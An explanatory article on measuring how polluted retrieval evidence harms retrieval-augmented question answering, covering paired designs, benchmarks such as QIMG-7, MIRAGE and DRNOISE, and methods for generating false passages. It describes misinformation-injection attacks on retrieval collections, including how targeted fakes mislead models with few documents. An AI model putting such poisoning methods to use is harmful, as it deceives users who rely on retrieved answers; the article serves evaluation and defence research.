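# Testing factual question answering with paired clean and polluted evidence

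## What is retrieval pollution, and what does a paired test compare?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program looks through a collection of documents or images for material on a question and adds what it finds to a language model's input. The model then writes an answer from the question and that material. Retrieval pollution occurs when some of the material is on the question's topic but false or misleading. To measure the damage, researchers can run a paired test, which compares the same system's answers to the same question with clean evidence and with polluted evidence. Clean evidence is retrieved material that the researchers have not altered.

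### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) dates from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). It combined the knowledge a language model stores in its parameters (the numbers inside the network) during training with an index of Wikipedia, which a trained retriever searched for each question. On three question-answering tasks, the combination beat models that relied on their parameters alone. RAG's appeal has changed little since. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes it as helping with factual questions beyond a model's training data but requiring extra storage and computation.

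In outline, a question passes through four steps.

1. A user asks something, for example when a theme park opened.
2. A retriever scores the items in its collection against the question and returns the few with the highest scores.
3. A program copies those items into the model's input along with the question. A passage may come with its title and web address, an image with its caption.
4. The model writes an answer.

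The retriever in step 2 scores passages by relevance and doesn't check whether they are true or reliable. BM25, a long-standing method, scores relevance mainly by the words that the question and passage share. Newer "dense" retrievers turn both into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. With either method, a passage with the wrong opening year can match the question just as well as a passage with the right one.

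The model may not correct for this in step 4, because if it also judges paragraphs by relevance, it will miss what the retriever missed. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) recorded which paragraphs models' answers agreed with and looked for features that predicted this. A paragraph's closeness to the question correlated strongly with agreement for every model except GPT-4, while readability and variety of vocabulary did not. The models tested, including LLaMA-2 Chat, are now several generations old, and given the GPT-4 exception, stronger models might behave differently.

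Polluted evidence also differs from irrelevant evidence because it offers a competing answer to the question. A search for the park's opening date might return an irrelevant page about roller coasters in Ohio, which wastes space but doesn't suggest a different date.

### One question under several conditions

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for polluted text and images. The paper begins with an example of this kind about Tokyo Disneyland, which opened in 1983 just outside Tokyo. Clean text supports the correct answer, while polluted text and an image suggest that the park opened in 1979 near Paris. All of this material is about Tokyo Disneyland, so a relevance filter would let it all through, and a model that blends everything it receives may give a confident wrong answer.

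In the paper's illustration the true and the false items arrive together. The benchmark itself keeps them apart. The five text passages that accompany a question are either all clean or all polluted, and the single image is likewise one or the other. Recast in that way, the Disneyland example gives four possible inputs:

| | Clean image | Polluted image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | Passages and image both fit the park near Tokyo | Passages fit the park near Tokyo; the image suggests 1979 and Paris |
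| Polluted text | Passages suggest 1979 and Paris; the image fits the park near Tokyo | Passages and image both suggest 1979 and Paris |

Each cell is a regime, one fixed combination of evidence conditions under which a system answers the question. The two cells in the left-hand column use the same question, model and image but different text, so the difference between their answers shows the effect of the false text. Similarly, comparing answers along the top row shows the effect of changing the image.

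The model receives no label identifying the cell or marking any item as clean or polluted. Its input holds the question, the title, address and excerpt of each passage, and the image with its own title, caption and source page. In every regime, the model is also instructed to prefer information that is consistent across sources and to say that it is uncertain if the evidence is unreliable or conflicting, so a model that repeats the Paris story does so despite that general warning.

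Within each regime, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov collect three answers from the same model. For the no-evidence answer, which they call parametric, the model sees only the question and must rely on its training. For the text-only answer, it sees the question and the passages. For the multimodal answer, it sees the passages and the image. They use the same instructions for all three and leave unused slots blank.

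The no-evidence answer matters because a fall in quality from clean to polluted evidence does not show whether the system would have done better without retrieval, as it would have in QIMG-7. Answers get a support score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the no-evidence answers average about 0.77. Text-only answers average 0.92 with clean evidence and 0.43 with polluted evidence, and multimodal answers average 0.91 and 0.49. Clean retrieval therefore raises the score by about 0.15 from the no-evidence average, while polluted retrieval lowers it by roughly 0.3, about twice as much.

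A second language model call produces those scores. This judging model reads the question, one answer and the clean evidence, and rates how well the evidence supports the answer. In the main experiments, it is again GPT-4o mini. Its input does not show which regime or method produced the answer. It uses the clean evidence even when the answering model saw only polluted passages, so an answer that faithfully repeats the Paris story from a polluted passage would score badly. The rating measures agreement with the clean evidence, so it approximates truth only as far as that evidence is correct.

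### From polluted collections to matched evidence

Early experiments polluted the whole collection that a retriever searches. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021, revised 2023), Pan, Kan and colleagues started with one million genuine Wikipedia passages and questions from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are short phrases in Wikipedia. Crowdworkers rewrote about 2,000 passages so that each still read naturally but contradicted the original on key points such as a date or a place. A text-generating model called BART-FG made more fakes in bulk by blanking out names and phrases and filling the gaps with different text. The researchers added the fakes to the collection and ran five question-answering models, each reading the five passages that the BM25 retriever returned.

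Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with a reference answer word for word. DeBERTa-V3, the strongest of the five models, scored 62.3 with the clean collection and 58.2 after the crowdworkers' fakes were added. It scored 48.1 with all the human and machine fakes, which made up about 4 percent of the collection. The score fell furthest, to 29.5, with a smaller batch of about 10,000 passages in which BART-FG had altered the phrases that answered the test questions. An attacker who knows the questions in advance therefore needs far fewer documents to do much more harm.

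BART-FG supplied up to ten fakes per passage and the crowdworkers only one, so the gap between the human and machine fakes doesn't show which source writes more convincing ones. When Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds directly on the same models, the human fakes showed no advantage.

Polluting the collection can both push true passages out of the retrieved results and add false ones. With the clean collection, BM25 ranked a passage containing the true evidence first for 57 percent of questions. With the targeted fakes added, that share dropped to 15 percent, and a passage with a fabricated answer came first for 47 percent. Some wrong answers must have arisen because the true passage never reached the model, and others because the model received both versions and gave the false answer. The exact-match score does not separate these two kinds of error.

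A smaller experiment in the same study comes much closer to a paired test. Both versions included the true passage. One added three fake rewrites of it, and the other added three random Wikipedia passages. The five models scored 12 to 18 points lower with the fakes than with the random passages, and human readers scored 69 instead of 87. The amount of text was comparable, so the loss cannot come merely from having more to read. This is decent evidence that polluted passages do harm that irrelevant ones do not, although the random passages differed from the fakes in topic as well as in truth. Three accurate passages about the same subject would have been a stricter comparison.

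The term "misinformation pollution" comes from *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), in which Yikang Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the false documents. They added one document per question, which came to around 0.1 percent of the collection or less. When the documents were written to support a false answer, exact match fell by 14 to 54 percent of its clean value in systems with a dense retriever and by 20 to 87 percent in systems with BM25. Most scores also fell when GPT-3.5 was not told to deceive and the documents were wrong only where it had made something up. Because the documents were again added to the collection, the results don't show how much of the drop came from the retriever and how much from the model.

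Later work used fixed sets of evidence. In *MIRAGE*, a paper about defending text-only RAG, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrieve passages for each question once, store them, and have a language model rewrite each one with at least one checkable error. Each question's clean and polluted sets contain the same number of passages on the same subjects, and a mixed set takes half its passages from each. A false passage can no longer displace a true one from the search results, because no search takes place between the conditions. The false passages still do harm. On a measure of the factual claims in long answers, GPT-4o mini averages 75.9 percent with no retrieval, 53.9 percent with the mixed sets and 39.9 percent with the fully polluted ones.

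### The QIMG-7 benchmark

QIMG-7 extends the matched design to images, using 110 English questions that call for answers of three to six sentences. Fifty come from LongFact, which contains open-ended prompts about entities, events and concepts. Biography (requests for short lives of people), AlpacaFact (the fact-seeking part of a larger collection of instructions) and FAVA (information-seeking queries) supply 20 each. *MIRAGE* draws on the same four datasets. Each question appears under 16 regimes, which combine two versions of the text (clean and polluted) with eight of the image (one clean and seven with different kinds of corruption, such as a false caption or a false claim printed across the picture). That makes 1,760 rows for each answering method tested, but the rows are far from independent because they come from only 110 different questions.

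Of 766 candidate questions, 761 passed Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov's construction checks, but they used only 110 because of the cost of evaluation. They took questions in dataset order up to a cap for each source. This selection is easy to reproduce, but it is not a random sample of the four datasets, let alone of the questions people ask.

They describe the benchmark as a post-retrieval stress test, meaning that the evidence is already stored when the test begins. The test assumes that an attacker may have altered the text, captions or images in that evidence, but cannot alter the question, the answering model or the judge. A low score under pollution therefore reflects how a model handles bad evidence after receiving it. QIMG-7 does not measure how often a real search engine would return such evidence.

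*MERRIN* (2026) is a benchmark for agents, which are systems that carry out their own searches. They must search noisy and conflicting web sources and work out whether they need text, images or some other medium. Each question has one short correct answer that cannot be found from text alone. An agent that fails may have searched badly or misread a good source. In QIMG-7, by contrast, every system gets the same passages and the same image, so a difference between two systems cannot come from the search.

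## Why does using the same question twice isolate the effect of pollution?

If a researcher gave a system clean evidence for one set of questions and polluted evidence for another, the average scores could differ because of the questions as well as the evidence. One set might be harder, cover more obscure subjects, or better suit what the model learned in training, and any of these would move the averages even if all the evidence were true. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the problem to exams from different years. If one candidate scores 50 percent this year and another scored 60 percent last year, last year's exam may have been easier.

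The datasets inside QIMG-7 show how much using different questions for clean and polluted text can distort the measured effect. With GPT-4o mini, multimodal answers to the LongFact questions average 0.988 with clean text and 0.672 with polluted text. For Biography, the averages are 0.834 and 0.267. A researcher who tested clean text on LongFact and polluted text on Biography would report a drop of 0.721. Swapping the datasets would give a drop of 0.162. The first estimate is more than four times the second, even though the model and the method of making falsehoods are the same. Using the same questions for both conditions gives drops of 0.316 for LongFact and 0.567 for Biography.

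Randomly assigning questions to the two conditions would remove the systematic error, but chance would still give one condition somewhat easier questions. A benchmark of 110 questions is small enough for that to matter. Asking every question under both conditions avoids the problem.

### The per-question effect

For each question, the effect of pollution is the polluted score minus the clean score. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all questions. If the model scores 1 on a question about Tokyo Disneyland with clean passages and 0.25 with polluted ones, the effect for that question is −0.75. If the model scores 0 with both kinds of evidence, the effect is zero, however hard the question is.

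In the simplest case, a question's difficulty lowers both scores by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels it exactly. But a false passage may have less effect on a model with good knowledge of the subject, so that knowledge can change the size of the effect as well as the starting score. The score differences then vary from question to question, and their mean combines effects of different sizes. Each score difference still compares two answers to the same question, so variation between questions cannot explain it.

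The choice of questions affects the mean. Eletter and colleagues average each question's scores over the eight versions of the image, then average within each dataset, then give the four datasets equal weight. Since LongFact has 50 questions and the others have 20 each, one Biography question counts two and a half times as much as one LongFact question. With this weighting, the published averages give a drop of 0.418. Counting every question equally would make it about 0.39.

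Pairing the results for each question also allows measurements that two separate averages cannot provide. *DRNOISE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 research tasks for agents that run their own searches. Each task comes with two collections of documents, identical except that one has an extra document explicitly stating a wrong answer. Because the tasks are the same, the researchers can calculate conditional deference, which is the share of tasks solved with the clean collection for which the model gave the planted answer when the extra document was present. This measures false-answer adoption, counting only the planted answer and no other errors.

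For GPT-5.4, accuracy falls from 81.7 to 15.7 percent and conditional deference is 80.4 percent, so both measures show a large effect of pollution. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, drops only 7.3 points, from 13.0 to 5.7 percent, but it gave the planted answer on 61.3 percent of the tasks it had solved with the clean collection. Its drop is small mainly because it solved so few tasks with the clean collection, so it isn't evidence of robustness. The 61.3 percent figure is rough because it is based on only about 13 tasks in each of three runs.

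### The gain in precision

Pairing also makes the estimate less noisy. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the clean and polluted scores across questions, and let r be the correlation between a question's two scores. The variance of the per-question difference d is

Var(d) = s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂

The last term is the reduction in variance from pairing. When questions that score well with clean evidence also tend to score well with polluted evidence, r is positive and the differences vary less. If the two conditions use different questions, chosen independently, their scores are uncorrelated and the last term is zero. In either design, dividing the variance by the number of questions per condition and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of its sampling error.

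Suppose both standard deviations are 0.4, the correlation is 0.5, and each condition has 110 questions. If the conditions use different questions, the variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 and the standard error is √(0.32/110), or about 0.054. If they use the same questions, the variance falls to 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16 and the standard error to about 0.038. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the estimate in the unpaired design and about 0.07 in the paired one. The unpaired design would need 220 questions per condition, or 440 different questions instead of 110, to match the paired design's precision.

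Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same result for two models that answer the same questions, and recommends the paired calculation wherever practical. His worked example also has equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, but he gives the reduction in variance as one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. By his formula, it should be one half, from 1/6 to 1/12, because the proportional reduction equals the correlation r when the variances are equal.

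It is less clear how large r is in a pollution test, because Miller compares two models reading the same input, whereas here one model reads two different inputs. Question difficulty and the model's own knowledge should raise r, since both affect the clean and the polluted answer. But r could be negative if the model scores highest with clean passages and lowest with polluted ones on the questions where it relies most on its evidence. Pairing would then make the estimate noisier, though the effect of this reliance seems unlikely to outweigh that of difficulty across a varied set of questions.

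The gain also shrinks when clean scores are near the top of the scale. Clean scores on LongFact average 0.988 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation, s₁, cannot exceed about 0.11. This makes the last term of the formula small whatever the correlation. Pairing on LongFact therefore guards against mismatched questions but may add little precision.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers on different runs. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise but not prediction noise, because the two answers in a pair are separate random draws. Researchers can reduce prediction noise by collecting several answers per question and averaging the scores.

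Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison can distinguish a difference of about 11 percentage points from chance. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests and pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than the data noise left after pairing. All of those tests scored answers for correctness, so the finding may not apply to graded ratings like the support score.

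QIMG-7 shows this noise directly. Eletter and colleagues generated a new no-evidence answer to each question in every regime, even though the input was the same each time. Polluting the text cannot affect answers written without it, so comparing them across regimes is a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. The no-evidence answers average 0.768 in the clean-text regimes and 0.765 in the polluted-text ones, a negligible difference.

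The gap is larger within single datasets, reaching 0.034 on FAVA even though each average covers 160 answers. That is about a tenth of the 0.346 drop in FAVA's multimodal answers, so the main finding still holds, but a difference of two or three hundredths on one dataset could easily be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind in its paired design, a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

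### Why a third condition is needed

A model can score lower with polluted evidence than with clean evidence for two reasons. Suppose a model doesn't know when a theme park opened, and scores 0 without evidence, 1 with clean passages and 0 with false ones. Pollution has deprived it of help but left it no worse off than retrieving nothing. Now suppose another model already knows the opening date, and scores 1 without evidence, 1 with clean passages and 0 with false ones. Retrieval has turned its right answer into a wrong one. The paired effect is −1 in both cases, which differ only in the score without evidence.

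With that third score, the drop splits into two parts:

clean − polluted = (clean − no evidence) + (no evidence − polluted)

The first bracket is the lost benefit, the improvement that clean retrieval would have brought. The second is the harm, or how far performance falls below what the model achieves with no evidence. For QIMG-7's multimodal answers, the drop of 0.418 consists of 0.142 of lost benefit and 0.276 of harm, so harm accounts for about two thirds of the drop.

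The first three columns of numbers below are averages that Eletter and colleagues published for GPT-4o mini. The last three are differences calculated from those averages and do not appear in their paper in this form.

| Questions | Clean text | No evidence | Polluted text | Drop | Lost benefit | Harm below no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 0.908 | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.418 | 0.142 | 0.276 |
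| LongFact | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.672 | 0.316 | 0.029 | 0.287 |
| Biography | 0.834 | 0.634 | 0.267 | 0.567 | 0.200 | 0.367 |
| AlpacaFact | 0.969 | 0.867 | 0.525 | 0.444 | 0.102 | 0.342 |
| FAVA | 0.841 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.346 | 0.236 | 0.110 |

On LongFact, the model scores 0.959 with no evidence, so clean retrieval can add almost nothing, and about nine tenths of the drop from clean to polluted evidence is harm. The drop on Biography is larger and splits more evenly between lost benefit and harm. The model knows less about the people in question, so clean passages raise its score by 0.200 over its unaided level, and false passages lower it by 0.367 from that level.

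LongFact and FAVA show most clearly why the third condition is needed. Their drops are close, at 0.316 and 0.346, so a test with only clean and polluted evidence would make them look about equally vulnerable. But the harm is 0.287 on LongFact and 0.110 on FAVA, where most of the drop is lost benefit. A system that recognised and ignored polluted evidence could avoid the harm by answering from memory, but it could not recover the lost benefit, because the knowledge was never in the model.

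These splits depend on what the no-evidence score measures. Using the same instructions in all three conditions avoids one difference between them, but a model instructed to use the provided evidence and then given none may hedge more than it would if simply asked the question. Hedged answers score poorly, so if this happened often, 0.766 is too low an estimate of how well the model can answer without evidence, and the true harm is larger than 0.276.

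Scoring against the clean evidence may also favour the clean condition, in which the model has just read that evidence. An answer from memory may lose credit for true facts that the clean passages don't mention. That too would lower the no-evidence score and make retrieval look more helpful than it is.

The split also doesn't show what happened on individual questions. Harm of 0.276 could mean moderate damage to most answers or complete reversal of a minority. It is also a net figure, so gains on some questions can offset part of the harm on others. For example, a polluted passage about an obscure person may keep some true details, and the model may score better with it than with no passage. Publishing all three scores for each question would let readers distinguish these cases.

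### What the subtraction removes and what it leaves

With pairing, anything fixed for a question is the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the average effect. This includes the question's wording, difficulty and subject, whatever the model learned about it in training, and the clean evidence against which the judge rates the answers. Researchers do not have to measure these things or even know about them.

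Pairing does not remove the effects of other differences between the clean and polluted passages. If the false passages were also shorter or more confident in tone, the per-question effect would include the effect of length or tone. Adding more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not separate these effects. The comparison isolates the effect of falsehood only if the researchers changed nothing else that affects the answers.

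*DRNOISE* explicitly acknowledges that adding one document to the collection may also change how the other documents rank, which excerpts the agent sees, what it searches for next and when it stops. Most of these changes are consequences of the false document. For example, if an agent stops early because it thinks it has found the answer, that is part of the harm the document does and should be counted in the effect.

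The false document also differs from the true evidence in how directly it gives an answer. In each task, the agent has to piece together the true answer from records such as shipment logs and certification entries, none of which states it outright, whereas the false document does state its answer outright. An agent may therefore follow the false document because it is easy to use, and comparing the two collections cannot separate the effect of that ease from the effect of the falsehood. This is a confound, a difference between conditions other than the one under study that could produce the observed result. A document that stated the true answer just as plainly would help separate the two effects.

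### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Linguists and language-processing researchers have long used the same logic. In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in only one sound but have different meanings, which shows that the sound difference matters in that language. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the grammatical knowledge of language models. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

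Warstadt and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, which sometimes gave odd results such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". They argue that this matters little, because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible and any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Similarly, a hard question matters little in a pollution test, because it is equally hard with clean and polluted evidence. But a sentence's probability also depends on its length and its particular words, which can change with the grammar. They therefore made the sentences in each pair equal in length, counted in vocabulary entries, and let them differ in at most one entry.

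Such tight control can make test items less realistic. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for often producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The same trade-off applies to pollution tests. Changing only one year in a passage comes close to a minimal pair, but misleading web pages rarely differ from accurate ones by one year. A full rewrite can be more realistic, but it is more likely to introduce other differences.

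Contrast sets are even closer to pollution tests because they start from existing test items. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to items from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer. One original item pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "dogs" to "cats" makes the statement false. Gardner and colleagues then tested models at or near the state of the art. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, the score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items.

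They also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On the photograph task, the model scored 76.4 percent on the original test and 61.1 percent on the edited items, but its consistency was only 30.1 percent. Like conditional deference, this measure can only be calculated from results matched item by item.

A lower score on edited items could just mean that the editing made them harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered original and edited items from four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same four datasets fell by between 4.6 and 15.2. Pollution tests would benefit from the same check, though it may show a larger drop in human scores. Human readers also did worse with the fake Wikipedia passages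 that Pan, Kan and colleagues used, so some of the difficulty of polluted evidence evidently affects people too.

Editing can also leave traces. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), the researchers checked for them by training several models to tell original texts from revised ones. A pollution test could use the same check. If a simple classifier can pick out the polluted passages without knowing any of the facts, the editing has changed something besides their truth.

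Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot certify success, because no set of edits covers every nearby case. Similarly, a large per-question effect shows that a system is vulnerable to the falsehoods in the test, but a small effect does not show how it would handle other falsehoods.

An important difference between contrast sets and pollution tests is whether the right answer changes with the text. Some of the DROP edits change the dates in a passage so that two events swap order. The right answer changes too, because the task is to report what the passage states. A pollution test may make the same kind of edit but keep the original answer, because the task is to report what is true. A model that follows its text faithfully will pass the contrast set and fail the pollution test.

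QIMG-7's instructions first tell the model to answer using the provided evidence, and only then warn about unreliable evidence. When all five passages are polluted, a model that repeats their claims follows the first instruction but gives a false answer. Part of the measured harm may therefore come from the model following instructions, and the paired scores alone can't show how much.

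## How are the clean and polluted texts made?

The four datasets behind *MIRAGE* and QIMG-7 contain only questions and no documents, so the researchers had to collect clean passages and then make false versions of them.

### The MIRAGE protocol

In *MIRAGE*, Eletter and colleagues prepare the text in four steps.

1. A script sends each question to Google Search and saves the title, snippet and web address of the top results. After removing duplicates, the researchers keep these results as a fixed pool of candidate passages.
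2. A dense retriever scores the pool against the question. The 20 passages with the highest scores become the clean set.
3. GPT-4o mini rewrites each of the 20 passages. It receives the question, the passage and the name of one kind of falsehood, and returns a false version with a short note on what it changed.
4. The researchers assemble three sets of 20 passages for each question. The clean set holds the originals, the fully polluted set holds the rewrites, and the mixed set holds ten of each.

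Nobody repeats the search after step 3, so the model still receives a text that rewriting has made less relevant to the question. A live search might have left that text out.

Every rewrite must stay on topic, keep a neutral encyclopedic tone and contain at least one checkable error. It must not include jokes, citations, web addresses or hints that the text is false. It should also keep 50 to 80 percent of the original's tokens (words or pieces of words). The protocol produces 15,320 false passages for 766 questions.

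### The four pollution families

The kind of falsehood named in step 3 is one of four pollution families. The table applies each family's definition to an invented passage about a fictional lighthouse. The clean version reads: "Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1874 and guided ships into the bay until 1931. A storm broke its lamp in 1902, but the keeper lit a replacement the next night."

| Family | What the rewrite does | Result |
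|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Changes one explicit, checkable fact and leaves the rest alone | "Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1894 and guided ships into the bay until 1931. A storm broke its lamp in 1902, but the keeper lit a replacement the next night." |
| Conflicting | Paraphrases the passage and reverses a checkable claim | "Harrow Point Lighthouse began guiding ships into the bay in 1874. After a storm broke its lamp in 1902, the keeper did not light a replacement." |
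| Misleading | Keeps some true statements but selects or frames them so that a reader draws a false conclusion | "Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1874 to guide ships into the bay. In 1902, a storm broke its lamp and left ships without a light." |
| Fabricated | Adds plausible details that do not exist | "Harrow Point Lighthouse opened in 1874 and guided ships into the bay until 1931. A storm broke its lamp in 1902, and the Northern Harbours Inquiry blamed the keeper." |

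Each sentence of the misleading version is true, but the passage leaves out the replacement lamp, so a reader may conclude that the lighthouse went dark for good in 1902. The family therefore fits poorly with a protocol that requires a checkable error in every passage.

The name "conflicting" is also slightly confusing, because it refers to a conflict between a rewritten passage and its original. A fully polluted set leaves out the originals, so the model being tested never gets both versions. The rewrites may well conflict with each other, though, because GPT-4o mini handles each passage separately. If three clean passages all give 1874 as the opening year, their rewrites could give 1894, 1847 and 1871.

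A fully polluted set can therefore contain many small falsehoods that disagree with one another, unlike the Tokyo Disneyland illustration, where text and image both point to Paris in 1979. *MIRAGE* introduces a defence that looks for this kind of disagreement. Because the polluted texts don't share one planted answer, neither benchmark can measure false-answer adoption the way *DRNOISE* does.

### Text pollution in QIMG-7

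QIMG-7 uses the same four families with fewer passages. Each of its 110 questions has five clean passages and five false rewrites, for a total of 550 polluted passages. Each question uses the same five rewrites for all eight versions of the image.

A program assigns a family to each passage before the rewriting starts. The assignment is random for LongFact, Biography and FAVA, and follows a fixed pattern for AlpacaFact. This is sensible because a model free to choose might use whichever family suited a passage best, making the family depend on the passage's content.

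Eletter and colleagues report the following counts for QIMG-7.

| Dataset | Unambiguous | Conflicting | Misleading | Fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 56 | 63 | 69 | 62 | 250 |
| Biography | 21 | 26 | 29 | 24 | 100 |
| AlpacaFact | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| FAVA | 21 | 27 | 30 | 22 | 100 |
| All | 118 (21.5%) | 156 (28.4%) | 148 (26.9%) | 128 (23.3%) | 550 |

Conflicting passages are the largest group only because of AlpacaFact. In the other three datasets together, misleading passages lead by 128 to 116.

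The generating model returned all 550 rewrites with the family label that the program had requested. This is weak evidence that the text fits the label, since the request specified which label to return. A better check would be to have readers sort a sample of the rewrites into families without seeing the labels.

QIMG-7 replaces all five passages together, so the model has no intact true passage to compare with the false ones. The only true information left is in the unedited parts of the rewritten passages, in the image if it is clean, and in the model's own memory. This makes the polluted condition severe, and it means QIMG-7 cannot show how many false passages it takes to mislead a model. The mixed sets in *MIRAGE* give one intermediate point between all clean and all polluted.

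Replacing all five texts at once also prevents researchers from separating the effects of the four families. A question's five rewrites usually come from several families, and the score applies to the whole answer. To find out whether fabricated details do more harm than changed dates, researchers would have to ask the model the same question once per family, each time with five rewrites from that family alone.

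### How large are the edits?

The two papers describe the amount of editing differently. *MIRAGE* calls its edits minimal, and its printed prompt requires GPT-4o mini to alter at least one concrete fact. The prompt printed for QIMG-7 requires at least two altered facts and has no instruction to keep the edit small. The *MIRAGE* prompt includes an instruction to leave most of the passage alone, but only in its description of the unambiguous family. It also omits the limits on token changes, so the researchers would have had to enforce them with a separate check.

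The examples in the appendix of *MIRAGE* suggest that not all of its edits are "minimal". The unambiguous example fits that description, as it moves the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva and keeps 17 of the sentence's 22 words. The conflicting example, about the United Nations Charter, changes the years of signing and entry into force from 1945 to 1950 and moves the signing from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The fabricated example adds a third yacht to America's Cup matches, renames the trophy and dates its introduction to 1820.

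The example of a misleading text doesn't fit the definition, which calls for selective framing without wholly new facts. It is about Kevin Mitnick, an American hacker who went to prison in the 1990s. The rewrite changes the year of his death, cuts his sentence from five years to three, and replaces his convictions for fraud and illegal interception with theft and trespassing. These are ordinary factual errors, and a reader who saw only the text would probably not classify it as framing. If many rewrites are like this one, the four families overlap a good deal in practice.

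QIMG-7's illustrations make the pollution look milder than it is. Each is a short sentence with one change, such as moving Marie Curie's chemistry Nobel Prize from 1911 to 1913. The actual passages contain several altered facts, as Eletter and colleagues note.

The two papers may even be describing the same rewrites. QIMG-7 takes its text from existing clean and polluted pools and starts from the same 766 questions as *MIRAGE*. The AlpacaFact counts also suggest this. In *MIRAGE*, each family has exactly 1,165 of the 4,660 false AlpacaFact passages, as it would if a program cycled through the four families over each question's 20 passages. The first five passages for each question would then contain one family twice and the other three once each. Over 20 questions, that gives 40, 20, 20 and 20, which is QIMG-7's distribution for AlpacaFact.

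This evidence is circumstantial, and anyone with the released files could check whether the rewrites are shared. If they are, the same passages have been described in two different ways, and "at least two altered facts" fits most of the printed examples better than "minimal edit" does.

QIMG-7's edits can be drastic. One published example asks what the model can say about the Palace of Versailles, and the polluted text describes a modestly decorated military headquarters in Lyon. Given that text and an image with a false caption about an office block in Berlin, the model answered that Versailles began as a fortress, now serves as a French military headquarters, and stands in Lyon. The judge scored this answer 0. With no evidence, the model answered the same question by describing a royal residence near Paris that Louis XIV expanded, and the judge scored that answer 1.

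The polluted text keeps the palace's name but hardly anything else that a guidebook would mention. The prompt forbids absurdity, yet many readers would immediately recognise this account as wrong. GPT-4o mini evidently had the right information too, but it still repeated the false version. So at least some of the measured harm comes from a model following the text it was given against very well-known facts.

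That is a different weakness from failing to notice a wrong year. A model that learned to reject the Lyon story might score much better on QIMG-7 and still accept 1894 for the lighthouse. The researchers chose this one example as an illustration, so it can't show how common such large edits are, but counting the altered facts in each of the 550 passages would.

### Replacing, adding and writing from scratch

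*MIRAGE* and QIMG-7 replace true passages with false ones. Changing 1874 to 1894, for example, removes the true date and adds a false one, so the drop in score includes the effects of both changes. This method works for testing how a system performs when its sources are wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from missing information.

A third version of the passage, with the date deleted, would help separate the two effects. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) includes a similar condition that replaces a document's useful content with on-topic filler.

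Researchers can also add a false document and leave the true ones in place, as in *DRNOISE*. One of its tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate and also delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records support the correct answer, Brindle Components. The added document, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication instead. This tests whether a system still gives the correct answer when it also sees a false one.

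The best possible score depends on how the polluted text is made. Adding false text to the clean evidence keeps the true information available, so a system that weighed the evidence perfectly could score as well as before. If false text replaces all the true information, even that system could rely only on its memory and would lose the benefit of the clean evidence.

A third approach is to write the false passages from scratch. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The clean set for each question is three short extracts from Wikipedia. To make the false passages, Yigit-Sert gave a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the question and its correct answer, and told it to write a confident, encyclopedia-style explanation that contradicts the answer. The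 model did not work from the Wikipedia extracts.

This construction tests how a system responds to text written to mislead on one particular question. The error always concerns the answer, whereas a rewritten passage may have its error in a detail irrelevant to the question. However, the true and false passages match less closely than an original and its rewrite, because they have different authors and can differ in style and directness as well as in truth.

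False passages written from scratch can either replace true passages or be added alongside them. Yigit-Sert replaced one, two or all three of the true passages with false ones. In the 2023 study of misinformation pollution, the researchers also used newly written false documents, generated by GPT-3.5, but added them to a collection that kept its true passages.

Each construction has produced a published drop.

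| Test | Construction | Model | Measure | Clean | Polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIMG-7, text-only answers | All five passages replaced with rewrites | GPT-4o mini | Average support score | 0.920 | 0.430 |
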